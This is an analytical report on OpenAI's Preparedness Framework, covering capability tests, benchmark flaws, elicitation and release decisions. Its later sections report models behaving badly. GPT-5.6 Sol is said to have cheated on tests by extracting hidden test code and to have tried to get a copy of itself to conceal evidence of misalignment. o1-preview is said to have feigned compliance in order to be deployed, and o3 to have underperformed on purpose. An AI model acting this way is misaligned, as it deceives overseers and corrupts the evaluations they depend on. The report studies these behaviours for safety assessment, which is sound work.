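These tests are better suited to judging whether a model matches a research engineer than how much it helps researchers, and OpenAI has described the High threshold both ways. In the December card, OpenAI defined High as "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer" and said the results ruled this out for GPT-5.2. The framework instead defines High by the model's effect on researchers. A model could be worse than an engineer at every difficult task and still have a comparable effect, because each researcher can run many copies of it at any hour. It could also do well on the tests and help researchers very little.

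A simple model shows why. Suppose a task takes a researcher T hours alone, the AI gets it right with probability s, and checking its answer takes a fraction c of the original time. If the answer is wrong, the researcher does the task from scratch. The expected time is then

cT + (1 − s)T = (1 + c − s)T

The AI saves time only if its success rate, s, is greater than c, the time spent checking its work as a fraction of the time the task takes without AI. In a hypothetical example, an AI that succeeds half the time saves the researcher 40% of the original time if checking takes 10% of it. If checking takes 70%, the task takes 20% longer than it would without the AI. Testing the model alone provides an estimate of s but not c.

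METR measured the overall effect of AI tools in a randomised trial of experienced open-source developers. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use the tools, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster. METR also ran an AI agent on a few of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but rarely passed a human review.

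This supports OpenAI's verdict, because it suggests scores from hidden tests exaggerate a model's value as an assistant. But the developers used tools from early 2025, before GPT-5, and worked on software they knew very well. OpenAI's researchers may gain more on unfamiliar code. The trial is most useful for showing that it is possible to measure what the threshold describes. The developers' mistaken impressions are also a reason not to replace such a trial with a staff survey.

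### METR's assessment

METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. For an 80% chance of success, the estimate fell to about 26 minutes. METR concluded that GPT-5 and further incremental development of similar models were unlikely to pose catastrophic risks through automated AI research or through AI systems that sustain themselves without human control.

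METR used a far higher bar for automated research than OpenAI did, asking whether AI could make researchers more than ten times faster. An assistant as good as a mid-career engineer would be very valuable but fall far short of that. METR's conclusion therefore doesn't confirm OpenAI's rating, since it could be correct even if GPT-5 had reached High.

METR also relied on OpenAI for information about the model's expected capabilities, its training pressures, how best to elicit its abilities, and the tools and access it would have. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. That review is informative only if training hasn't taught the model to hide its reasoning, and METR needed OpenAI's assurance that it hadn't. In its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed OpenAI's assurances and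 wrote that it had assumed they were true without verifying them.

Flawed tests caused some of GPT-5's failures. When METR removed seven problematic tasks, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by about 28%, to just under three hours. The new estimate is well within the original margin of error and wouldn't have changed METR's conclusion.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

A much larger problem of this kind turned up in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults that OpenAI had used to rate models from o1 to o3. The benchmark has 500 problems, and hidden tests check a model's fix for each one. The best score was 74.9% around the time of GPT-5's release.

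OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that was not given in the instructions, so a correct fix with another name would fail. Others checked for features the instructions didn't mention.

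These flaws lower scores, which is dangerous when low scores are used to argue that a model lacks a capability. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved 75% of the whole benchmark but none of these problems would have solved about 90% of the fair ones.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Every model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, in one case by recalling a setting from the software's release notes. GPT-5 did the probing and was not examined, so the audit does not estimate how much memorization raised GPT-5's scores.

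The two errors don't predictably cancel out. Memorised answers, like the ones deep research looked up, raise scores, so they do little to weaken a below-High verdict, but unfair tests lower scores and could hide a real ability. Even so, the audit does little to weaken the self-improvement verdict, because OpenAI based it on its models' weakness at research and had conceded since o3 that they were good at well-specified coding. By November 2025, its system cards no longer included SWE-bench Verified among the self-improvement tests.

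The audit raises more concern about the remaining evaluations, because OpenAI also grades the pull requests with hidden tests, which could reject correct solutions if they are too strict. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, had the same problem. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken and warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

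### How long the verdicts lasted

OpenAI continued to rate its models below High in cybersecurity for just under six months, until GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. On 5 March, it extended the protections for High to a general-purpose model for the first time (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). Astra was designated Critical in September, less than 13 months after GPT-5's release.

The self-improvement rating lasted longer. OpenAI repeated it for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex was therefore rated High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, and below High in self-improvement. That combination is plausible, because a model can check whether an attack worked and try again, but in research it often has to judge whether a result means anything. But OpenAI also had clearer evidence in cybersecurity, where its models had begun to pass the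 tests. For self-improvement, it had no published passing score and no measurement of its own researchers.

METR's time horizon has also become harder to use as an outside check. METR (2026) reported in June that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model in the series, depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs.

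## Which model, version or product a rating covers

OpenAI uses the name GPT-5 for five models, one of which also has a more powerful setting. It rates the whole series below High in cybersecurity, but supports that rating mainly with tests of two of the models. To extend those results to the whole series, OpenAI needs premise 4 of the inability argument, that the tested system is the released one or is no weaker than it.

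OpenAI can therefore test an unfinished or unreleased model, but the premise fails if the product improves after the tests or has tools that the tested system lacked.

### Unfinished versions of o1 and o3

OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on a "near-final" version of o1. Before the release on 5 December 2024, it trained the model further to follow instructions and formats more closely. The base model stayed the same, and OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied.

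But the version of o1 that OpenAI tested scored below o1-preview at hacking, largely because it followed instructions less well, according to OpenAI. The released o1 was better at following instructions, so it may also have been better at hacking. Its rating would probably still have been Low, because o1-preview was also rated Low.

o1-preview had also improved late in its development, nearly tripling its score on the professional challenges between its near-final and final versions.

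OpenAI added its explanation of the two o1 versions to the system card on 19 December, two weeks after publishing the card. The card does not cover the improved o1 that OpenAI launched on 17 December.

OpenAI tested intermediate versions of o3 and o4-mini, then repeated the automated tests on the launch candidates. This is a better procedure because it can catch any late jump in ability that an automated test can detect. Work by outside experts is harder to repeat at the last minute. METR had 15 days with the two models, and its published results come from earlier versions.

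In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing times. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee told the newspaper that testing versions still under development was bad practice. OpenAI replied that these versions were nearly identical to the final models. That may be true of their training, but o1-preview's scores show that a late version and a final one can perform quite differently.

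None of the known differences came close to changing a rating in 2024, when the models were far below High. The criticism is stronger now that a rating can depend on a few attempts at one test, as it did for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. A late round of training could easily change the results of that many attempts.

### Research versions that nobody else can use

For o1, the Safety Advisory Group rated the "pre-mitigation" version, a research model that OpenAI never released, and then gave the public model the same risk levels. This is cautious if safety training only removes abilities. However, the hacking scores OpenAI quotes for o1 come from the version with safety training, so in cybersecurity OpenAI applied the public model's results to the research model.

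The verdict on o3 also draws on several versions.

| Test | Version of o3 behind the reported result |
|---|---|
| Long written biology questions | Helpful-only |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Several; helpful-only with browsing scored highest |
| Hacking challenges | Browsing off |
| Simulated networks | With and without browsing, with and without refusals |
| SWE-bench Verified | Several; helpful-only scored highest |
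| OpenAI pull requests | Launch candidate, browsing off |
| PaperBench | Launch candidate, browsing off |

OpenAI turned browsing off in three of these tests to keep the model from looking up answers and to protect the company's own code. The public o3 can browse, so the tested system was weaker than the product in that respect, which makes premise 4 harder to defend.

Results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggest that helpful-only models aren't always the strongest versions, though they are expected to be because they don't refuse. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, the ordinary gpt-5-thinking scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. For o3 the scores were 58.3% and 46.0%. SecureBio found that refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so removing them could raise the scores little. The training that removed them may have weakened the models somewhat,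 but the two GPT-5 versions also carried labels dated 13 days apart, so other changes could be responsible.

OpenAI can avoid this problem by testing both versions and using the higher score. It did so in one chart for o1, though only to make the chart easier to read.

Smaller models are not reliably weaker. o4-mini beat o3 at replicating research papers and, in Irregular's tests, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI was right to test the two separately before covering both in one verdict.

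### New tools for the same model

A browser can make an unchanged model more capable. It helped the launch version of o3 on the tacit knowledge questions, but OpenAI found no such gain for o4-mini. Because the benefit varies by model, OpenAI can't test models without a browser and then add a standard correction to their scores.

In the hacking tests, models run code on a Linux machine. An ordinary chatbot has nothing like it, so the tested system is stronger than the product and premise 4 holds. ChatGPT agent has its own terminal, which narrows that gap. Developers who reach a model through the API, OpenAI's service for building software on its models, can also connect it to their own tools. Version 2 allows for this by calling for tests with the "best presently-available scaffolds", whatever the product itself includes.

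Computer control is harder to cover with written tests. Version 2 of the framework lists ordering materials over the internet as an example of what OpenAI's biology tests measure. A chat model can explain how to place an order, but an agent might place it itself. The four written tests that OpenAI gave to both o3 and ChatGPT agent cannot detect this difference.

A new model may be less capable than an older product with more tools. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT agent still had the highest scores on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the collegiate hacking challenges and a set of freelance programming jobs. Further training may explain part of its lead.

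OpenAI ran the framework's tests on GPT-5 at the highest verbosity it had trained into the model, which was higher than any setting it offered developers. It warned that changes in verbosity can change the scores.

### GPT-5's router

In ChatGPT, a router sends each request either to gpt-5-main, which answers quickly, or to gpt-5-thinking, which reasons first. The choice depends on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed, and what the user asks for, such as "think hard about this". When users reach their usage limit, mini versions take over. Developers can directly choose gpt-5-thinking, its mini version or the still smaller nano version. The pro setting gives gpt-5-thinking more computing power by running work in parallel.

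| Model or setting | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Treated as High by name, after testing | Below High, after testing |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | Treated as High by name, after testing | Below High as part of the series |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | High if the label covers the whole launch | Below High, after testing |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | High if the label covers the whole launch | Below High as part of the series |
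| gpt-5-main and its mini version | High if the label covers the whole launch | Below High as part of the series |

The biology column is uncertain because OpenAI treats "gpt-5-thinking" as High in the card's introduction but "this launch" as High in the biology section. If the label covers only gpt-5-thinking, the router can move a conversation from a model with the High label to one without it.

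This would be harmless if the other models were clearly weaker. That is a fair guess for gpt-5-main, which OpenAI presents as the successor to GPT-4o. But gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking on the simulated networks. Without help, it broke into the easiest network twice in 30 attempts, while the larger model never did. That could be luck, since if two equally good models had two successes between them, the smaller one would get both about a quarter of the time. But with hints, the mini version solved that network consistently and became the first model to break into the online shop. OpenAI says this is probably because gpt-5-thinking's attempts were usually shorter.

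OpenAI therefore needs a different argument for each model to reach the same verdict. It can say that gpt-5-thinking solved no network without help, but it has to argue that the one network the mini version solved was too easy to count. The second argument is reasonable but less secure. ChatGPT users who run out of requests to the larger model may also be switched to the mini version, which did better on this hacking test.

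OpenAI tested the pro setting in biology because extra computation can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already close to High. It reports no pro results on the simulated networks. This omission is less serious because OpenAI counts a network as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, which captures some of the benefit of working in parallel. OpenAI names only gpt-5-thinking in its verdict on AI self-improvement.

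OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models, so the product can change after the rating even if every model in it stays the same. Users can ask for more reasoning and developers can bypass the router, so a rating of the whole system should reflect the strongest model that anyone can reach.

### When version 2 requires a new assessment

Version 2 applies to deployments, so a new product can need an assessment even if the model inside it is old. A new or updated deployment is covered if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risk. OpenAI gives four examples:

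- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents for internal use only;
- a major change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or adding significant features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply;
- an incremental update or distilled model (one trained to imitate another) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

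Releasing a model's weights also calls for harder tests, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Version 2 of the framework therefore says OpenAI should fine-tune the model during testing, as an attacker might.

A footnote narrows the last example. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model already found to be below High, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. The footnote makes sense for quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, but it is riskier for fine-tuning, which can teach a model new skills.

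OpenAI may need to test a model to learn that it has improved unexpectedly. Few people would have predicted from the names that gpt-5-thinking-mini would beat gpt-5-thinking at breaking into networks. Small updates could also add up to a large gain even if none of them alone gave OpenAI a reason to test the model. Running the automated tests that need few resources on every update would largely solve both problems.

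Once OpenAI has a Safeguards Report for High capability in a category, a later model that reaches High may not need a new assessment for that threshold. OpenAI used its GPT-5 label similarly, saying it treated the model as High in biology "primarily" to be ready for future updates.

If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Version 2 does not require the group to publish that decision.

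### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025, one day before it published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. It issued no system card for the model. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Version 1 was still in force at launch, but version 2's rules are a useful test of the decision not to issue a card.

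Version 2 gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term. If it means a clear advance on earlier models of the same kind, there is a good case that GPT-4.1 qualifies. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4.1* that the new models scored higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks. In OpenAI's own comparison, paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5 less than two months before GPT-4.1's release.

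OpenAI's position is stronger if a frontier model has to be among the most capable models of any kind. GPT-4.5 had scored below the company's reasoning models on most of the framework's tests, so beating GPT-4.5 at coding did not put GPT-4.1 near High. OpenAI rated deep research below High in February and o3 below High two days after GPT-4.1's launch. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than both in every category, it had no plausible chance of reaching High.

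GPT-4.1's ability to take in more than a million tokens at once deserved a closer look. GPT-4o had failed some hacking challenges because it filled its context window, so a much larger window might have removed one cause of failure. OpenAI could have checked this with the automated hacking tests it already had.

GPT-4.1 probably fell outside version 2's scope, but only because of a comparison that OpenAI did not publish with the launch. Amdo's statement also does not make clear whether OpenAI ran the tests and found nothing or decided not to run them. Version 2 would not have settled this for the public, because it commits OpenAI to publishing results only for "major deployments", another term it does not define.

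OpenAI later brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and GPT-4.1 mini to both free and paying users. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported that the company still did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, though it promised to publish internal safety results more often and opened a web page for them. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and leave the API unchanged.

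What OpenAI publishes about a model also depends on how it releases the model. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-4.1 models, had no system card. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-nano, appears in the GPT-5 system card because OpenAI released it as part of the GPT-5 family.

### Models used only inside OpenAI

Version 2's examples of covered systems include significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier. Other frontier models are included only if OpenAI plans to release them externally. OpenAI can still assess a model during development, and commits to doing so if its forecasts justify treating the model as one that could pose a severe risk even before release.

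The safeguards vary too, since only a High rating in cybersecurity requires protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which has High cybersecurity protections, includes a section on misalignment and internal deployment.

Testing a model just before its public release is too late for some risks. METR pointed this out when it assessed whether GPT-5 could accelerate AI research, sabotage it or spread without human control. If METR had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because OpenAI could have been using the model internally and a thief could have stolen it. METR recommended assessing such risks before or during training, with enough margin to cover further development.

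The problem is greatest for AI self-improvement, because that threshold concerns the model's effect on OpenAI's own researchers, who may have newer models or better tools than the public does. For GPT-5, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it knew of no internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance. That assurance reduces the concern about tools, but if the researchers are using a stronger model, a below-High rating for the public one is little evidence about self-improvement.

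## How hard OpenAI tried to bring out each model's abilities

A low score supports a below-High rating only if the testers brought out most of what the model can do (premise 3 of the inability argument). OpenAI promised to try hard to do this in both versions of its framework, but the promises differed.

In version 1, OpenAI committed to testing the "worst known case" in each category. It would test both the base model, with tailored prompts, and versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, with no safety measures in place. It would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

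In version 2, OpenAI aims to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get out of the AI model. This means testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software and the highest settings. But the effort now depends on how much access attackers will have, and OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what it might do if it releases the weights. OpenAI no longer firmly promises fine-tuning for misuse when a model stays on its servers.

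The change makes sense if fine-tuning is only meant to imitate an attacker who can retrain the model. But Clymer and colleagues recommended fine-tuning to show that a model lacks an ability, and that reason applies even if nobody outside OpenAI ever gets access to the weights.

### Promise and practice

| System | Version without refusals | Custom training | Attempts per hacking challenge | Tools | Some reported testing times |
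|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | In the biology study | "Where relevant" | 10 | Linux with hacking tools, up to 30 rounds of use | About a week for OpenAI's tests |
| o1-preview and o1 | Yes | "Where relevant" | 12 | The same, up to 60 rounds | METR: 6 days with o1-preview |
| Deep research | Yes | Among the methods OpenAI lists | 12 | Linux, with browser on and off | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | Yes | Used to remove refusals | 12 | Linux, browser off | METR: 15 days |
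| ChatGPT agent | In biology | Used to remove refusals | – | Browser and terminal | Biosecurity experts: 3–5 hours each |
| GPT-5 | In biology | Used to remove refusals | 12 on each simulated network | Linux | – |

OpenAI kept its promise about refusals fairly well. Its promise about fine-tuning is harder to check, as the dispute over GPT-4o shows. Stein-Perlman found no fine-tuning in that model's tests, but OpenAI had specially trained the version that answered dangerous biology questions, which counts as fine-tuning. His objection is therefore too strong if taken literally. Still, Version 1 of the framework had promised models designed for the particular misuse being tested. Removing refusals does not teach a model to hack or persuade, and OpenAI describes no version of GPT-4o trained for either.

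For o3, OpenAI again mentions custom training, and its example is again a helpful-only model.

The number of attempts also matters. A model that solves a challenge 1% of the time has an 11% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts, and a 70% chance in 120. OpenAI's choice of 12 is a guess about how many times an attacker would try. For deep research and o3, OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and calculated the 12-attempt score "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one complete attempt). If that means the best 12 of the 16, the models in effect had 16 attempts, which is slightly more generous than 12.

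### Less time for testing

Testers need time to find out how to get good work from a new model. METR had only two weeks to test o1-preview. With basic supporting software, the model did worse than public models on METR's tasks. After METR adapted the software, for instance by having the model choose among several options at each step, o1-preview did about as well as the best public model. According to OpenAI, METR thought that more computing power or a little fine-tuning would have raised the results further, and that few of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits.

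This is why the cuts in testing time that the Financial Times reported in April 2025 matter. OpenAI defended faster testing in version 2 of the framework, published that month. Reasoning models let it release improvements more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with periodic deeper studies to check those tests.

Automation saves time when testers already know how to run a model well. It can rerun the same tests on an updated version overnight. But automation alone would not have made the changes METR made for o1-preview, because someone first had to notice that the model was struggling with its tools. A shorter schedule is therefore riskier for a new type of model than for a small update to a familiar one.

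### Why a lower bound is not enough

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI regards the abilities found in any one-time attempt to bring them out as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In the system cards for deep research and o3, it warns that more prompting, further fine-tuning, longer attempts or different supporting software could reveal more.

This is honest, but it weakens the argument for a below-High rating. Let S be the measured score, A the score the model would get with the best methods available to an attacker, and T the score at which testers would start to worry. A lower bound means that

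A ≥ S

For a low score to count as evidence of inability, OpenAI needs to show that the model's actual ability is below the threshold, and a score below the threshold doesn't establish this. If a model scores 59% and the threshold is 75%, its actual ability could be 60% or 90%.

A lower bound is much better evidence that A is above T than that A is below it. If S is above T, then A is too, and better testing would only confirm the result. The caveat therefore doesn't weaken a finding that a model has reached a warning score.

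To repair the argument, OpenAI would need an upper limit on the improvement still to come. Call it G. Then A ≤ S + G, and A is safely below T if

S + G < T

The score in the example supports the rating only if better methods could add less than 16 points, which is a demanding condition. o1-preview's score on the collegiate hacking challenges rose by 25 points in under three months, when OpenAI changed its testing method. o3-mini scored 22 points higher on software repairs with OpenAI's own tools than with simpler software, although the two scores came from slightly different versions of the model.

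OpenAI has not published T for these hacking tests. In the deep research and o3 cards, it writes that better methods "could substantially increase observed performance" on the hacking challenges, but it gives no figure for that increase, G. A substantial G requires a wide gap between S and T, and readers can't tell how wide the gap was without knowing T.

OpenAI's "most generous estimate" of deep research's hacking scores allowed only for answers the model had looked up online. It included no safety margin for abilities that the tests had missed. The September 2024 card for o1-preview describes something a little closer to such a margin, since the Safety Advisory Group looks further when a result approaches or crosses a threshold. OpenAI doesn't say how near the threshold a result must be to prompt this.

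METR's judgement on GPT-5 included a margin for further incremental development, and METR later relied on it for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But OpenAI can't apply that margin to its High threshold, because METR's threshold for automated research was much higher.

OpenAI's main answer to the problem is continued monitoring. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI says it accounts for the uncertainty, monitors new techniques and reassesses its tests as needed. In the deep research card, it adds that releasing models in stages and monitoring their use improves its understanding of what they can do. This is a reasonable policy for a model on OpenAI's servers, because the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model. But the policy supports the claim that OpenAI expects to notice in time if the rating was wrong, which is weaker than the claim that the model is below High.

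### gpt-oss: training a model to be dangerous

OpenAI released the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Anyone who downloaded the models could keep using and changing them, so OpenAI could not count on correcting a mistake about them after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and hacking before deciding to release it.

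OpenAI assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI then trained a near-final version of gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, using the same software as for its reasoning models.

To remove refusals, OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, OpenAI also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data. Early experiments had shown it was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had o3 insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 challenges, kept the professional-level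 ones for the final test, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

The training substantially improved many of gpt-oss's biology scores, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still did worse than human experts at correcting protocols, the skill OpenAI had specifically tried to teach it. A helpful-only o3 scored higher than gpt-oss on all of OpenAI's biology tests except the tacit knowledge test, where gpt-oss was one point ahead. The two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests.

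The training hardly improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and it failed all five simulated networks unless it had hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon on a promising approach. It had web access but didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts.

Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a stronger model, and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points. They then fitted a curve to the results of repeated attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but that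 doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

This is the closest OpenAI has come to estimating G. It specified the attacker, tried several ways to raise the score, and reported how much each one added. The paper acknowledges the estimate's limits. The training data were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were simple, and nobody put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A more ambitious attacker might do better, so the result is still strictly a lower bound, but it is a much more informative one because many attempts to raise the score had little effect.

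OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune o3 as it did gpt-oss, and this difference strengthens the case that gpt-oss was below High. OpenAI had already judged o3's ordinary scores too low for High, and gpt-oss mostly scored lower still, even after training designed to make it dangerous. If OpenAI was right about o3's scores, gpt-oss was below High too. The inability argument is weaker for o3, the more capable model, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have scored after malicious fine-tuning.

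The argument depends on OpenAI having set the threshold in the right place, and its precautionary High label for ChatGPT agent had already made that uncertain in biology. The agent's advantage over o3 was in searching for and combining sources. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to browse, using data from deep research, so this skill deserved a direct test.

The paper also gives the warning score for a new test of laboratory troubleshooting as that of an expert at the 80th percentile. It describes the 54% human score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended the same way, whereas the o3 system card calls that figure the expert "consensus". If the paper's description is right, o3 scored below a single strong scientist on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, and the standard was less demanding than "consensus" implies.

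OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues considered the model far from High in that category and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change this. They may well be right, but no experiment supports their estimate of G.

### Models that may recognise a test

Poor prompts and short testing schedules lower scores by accident. A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested, and giving it more attempts would not necessarily reveal this.

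Apollo Research found an early sign of such behaviour in o1-preview. Apollo strongly steered the model towards a goal, then let it find a file showing that its developers wanted something else. In some runs, when the model had reason to think it would be deployed only if it complied, it did what the developers wanted and reasoned that it could later pursue the goal Apollo had steered it towards. Apollo had built the situation to provoke this, and the model was not hiding an ability. But the experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, which deliberate underperformance also requires. Apollo later saw o3 underperform on purpose in similar artificial settings.

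In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI proposes that if testers can't overcome a model's deliberate underperformance, they use "a conservative upper bound" on what it would have scored otherwise. A below-High rating requires an upper bound whatever the reason for a low score, but OpenAI explicitly asks for one only when the model may be underperforming deliberately.

The training used on gpt-oss offers a partial check, because a model rewarded for success has less opportunity to keep failing on purpose. But Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced system might resist such training.

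By June 2026, there was more evidence for this concern. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR found this partly reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse misbehaviour. METR said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, testers would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell whether a later model with a clean record was behaving well or avoiding detection.

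### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers have to decide what counts as success even when a model tries hard. METR tried to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, as it had for o3 and GPT-5. METR had good access, including to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same supporting software.

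METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
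|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure reliably |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, for the same model and the same attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

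METR's usual method, which scores cheating as failure, is sensible for measuring what the model has shown it can do honestly. But an attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task properly, so scoring it as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. Discarding such attempts avoids that assumption but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The usual method is the least cautious of the three for an inability argument, because it produces the lowest score.

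Whether cheating should count as success also depends on the danger being tested. A research assistant that fakes its results is of little use, so cheating should not count as progress towards a High rating in self-improvement. In cybersecurity, finding a way round a system's rules is much of the skill being tested, and OpenAI counted o1-preview's unforeseen shortcuts as solved challenges.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

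## Who decides: internal reports, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership

METR could give its opinion of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI decided whether to release it. Inside the company, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the same kind of mixed evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI describes the procedure in version 2 of the framework.

### From test results to a release

1. OpenAI runs its automated tests on every covered model before release and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report.
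2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or expert red-teaming.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI sets out its protections in a Safeguards Report. It can reuse safeguards from earlier releases.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, request more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger ones or a more limited release.
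5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The two reports require very different amounts of reasoning. A Capabilities Report needs only the test results and any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to read them. One such observation would be that o3-mini scored 0% on one test because it kept calling a tool that didn't exist. OpenAI doesn't require the report to explain why the tests fit the threshold or to estimate how likely the rating is to be wrong.

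A Safeguards Report must identify the ways a particular release could lead to severe harm and match each one to safeguards. It must also present evidence of how well the safeguards work, assess the remaining risk and state any notable limitations. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. For a biological threat, the report might claim that users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trusted people have access.

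OpenAI has to write a structured argument when it considers a model dangerous, but not when it considers one too weak to be dangerous. If OpenAI mistakenly rates a model below High, it also doesn't have to write the Safeguards Report, the document most likely to reveal the mistake.

Whenever the group judges the safeguards, it also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. Presumably a model adds less danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. This part of the assessment is separate from OpenAI's right to publicly relax its safeguards after a rival's release.

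### What "may conclude" permits

If scores on the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the group "may conclude" that the model is below High and recommend no further action, but it doesn't have to. It can also distrust low scores and ask for a deep dive, which helps protect against weak tests.

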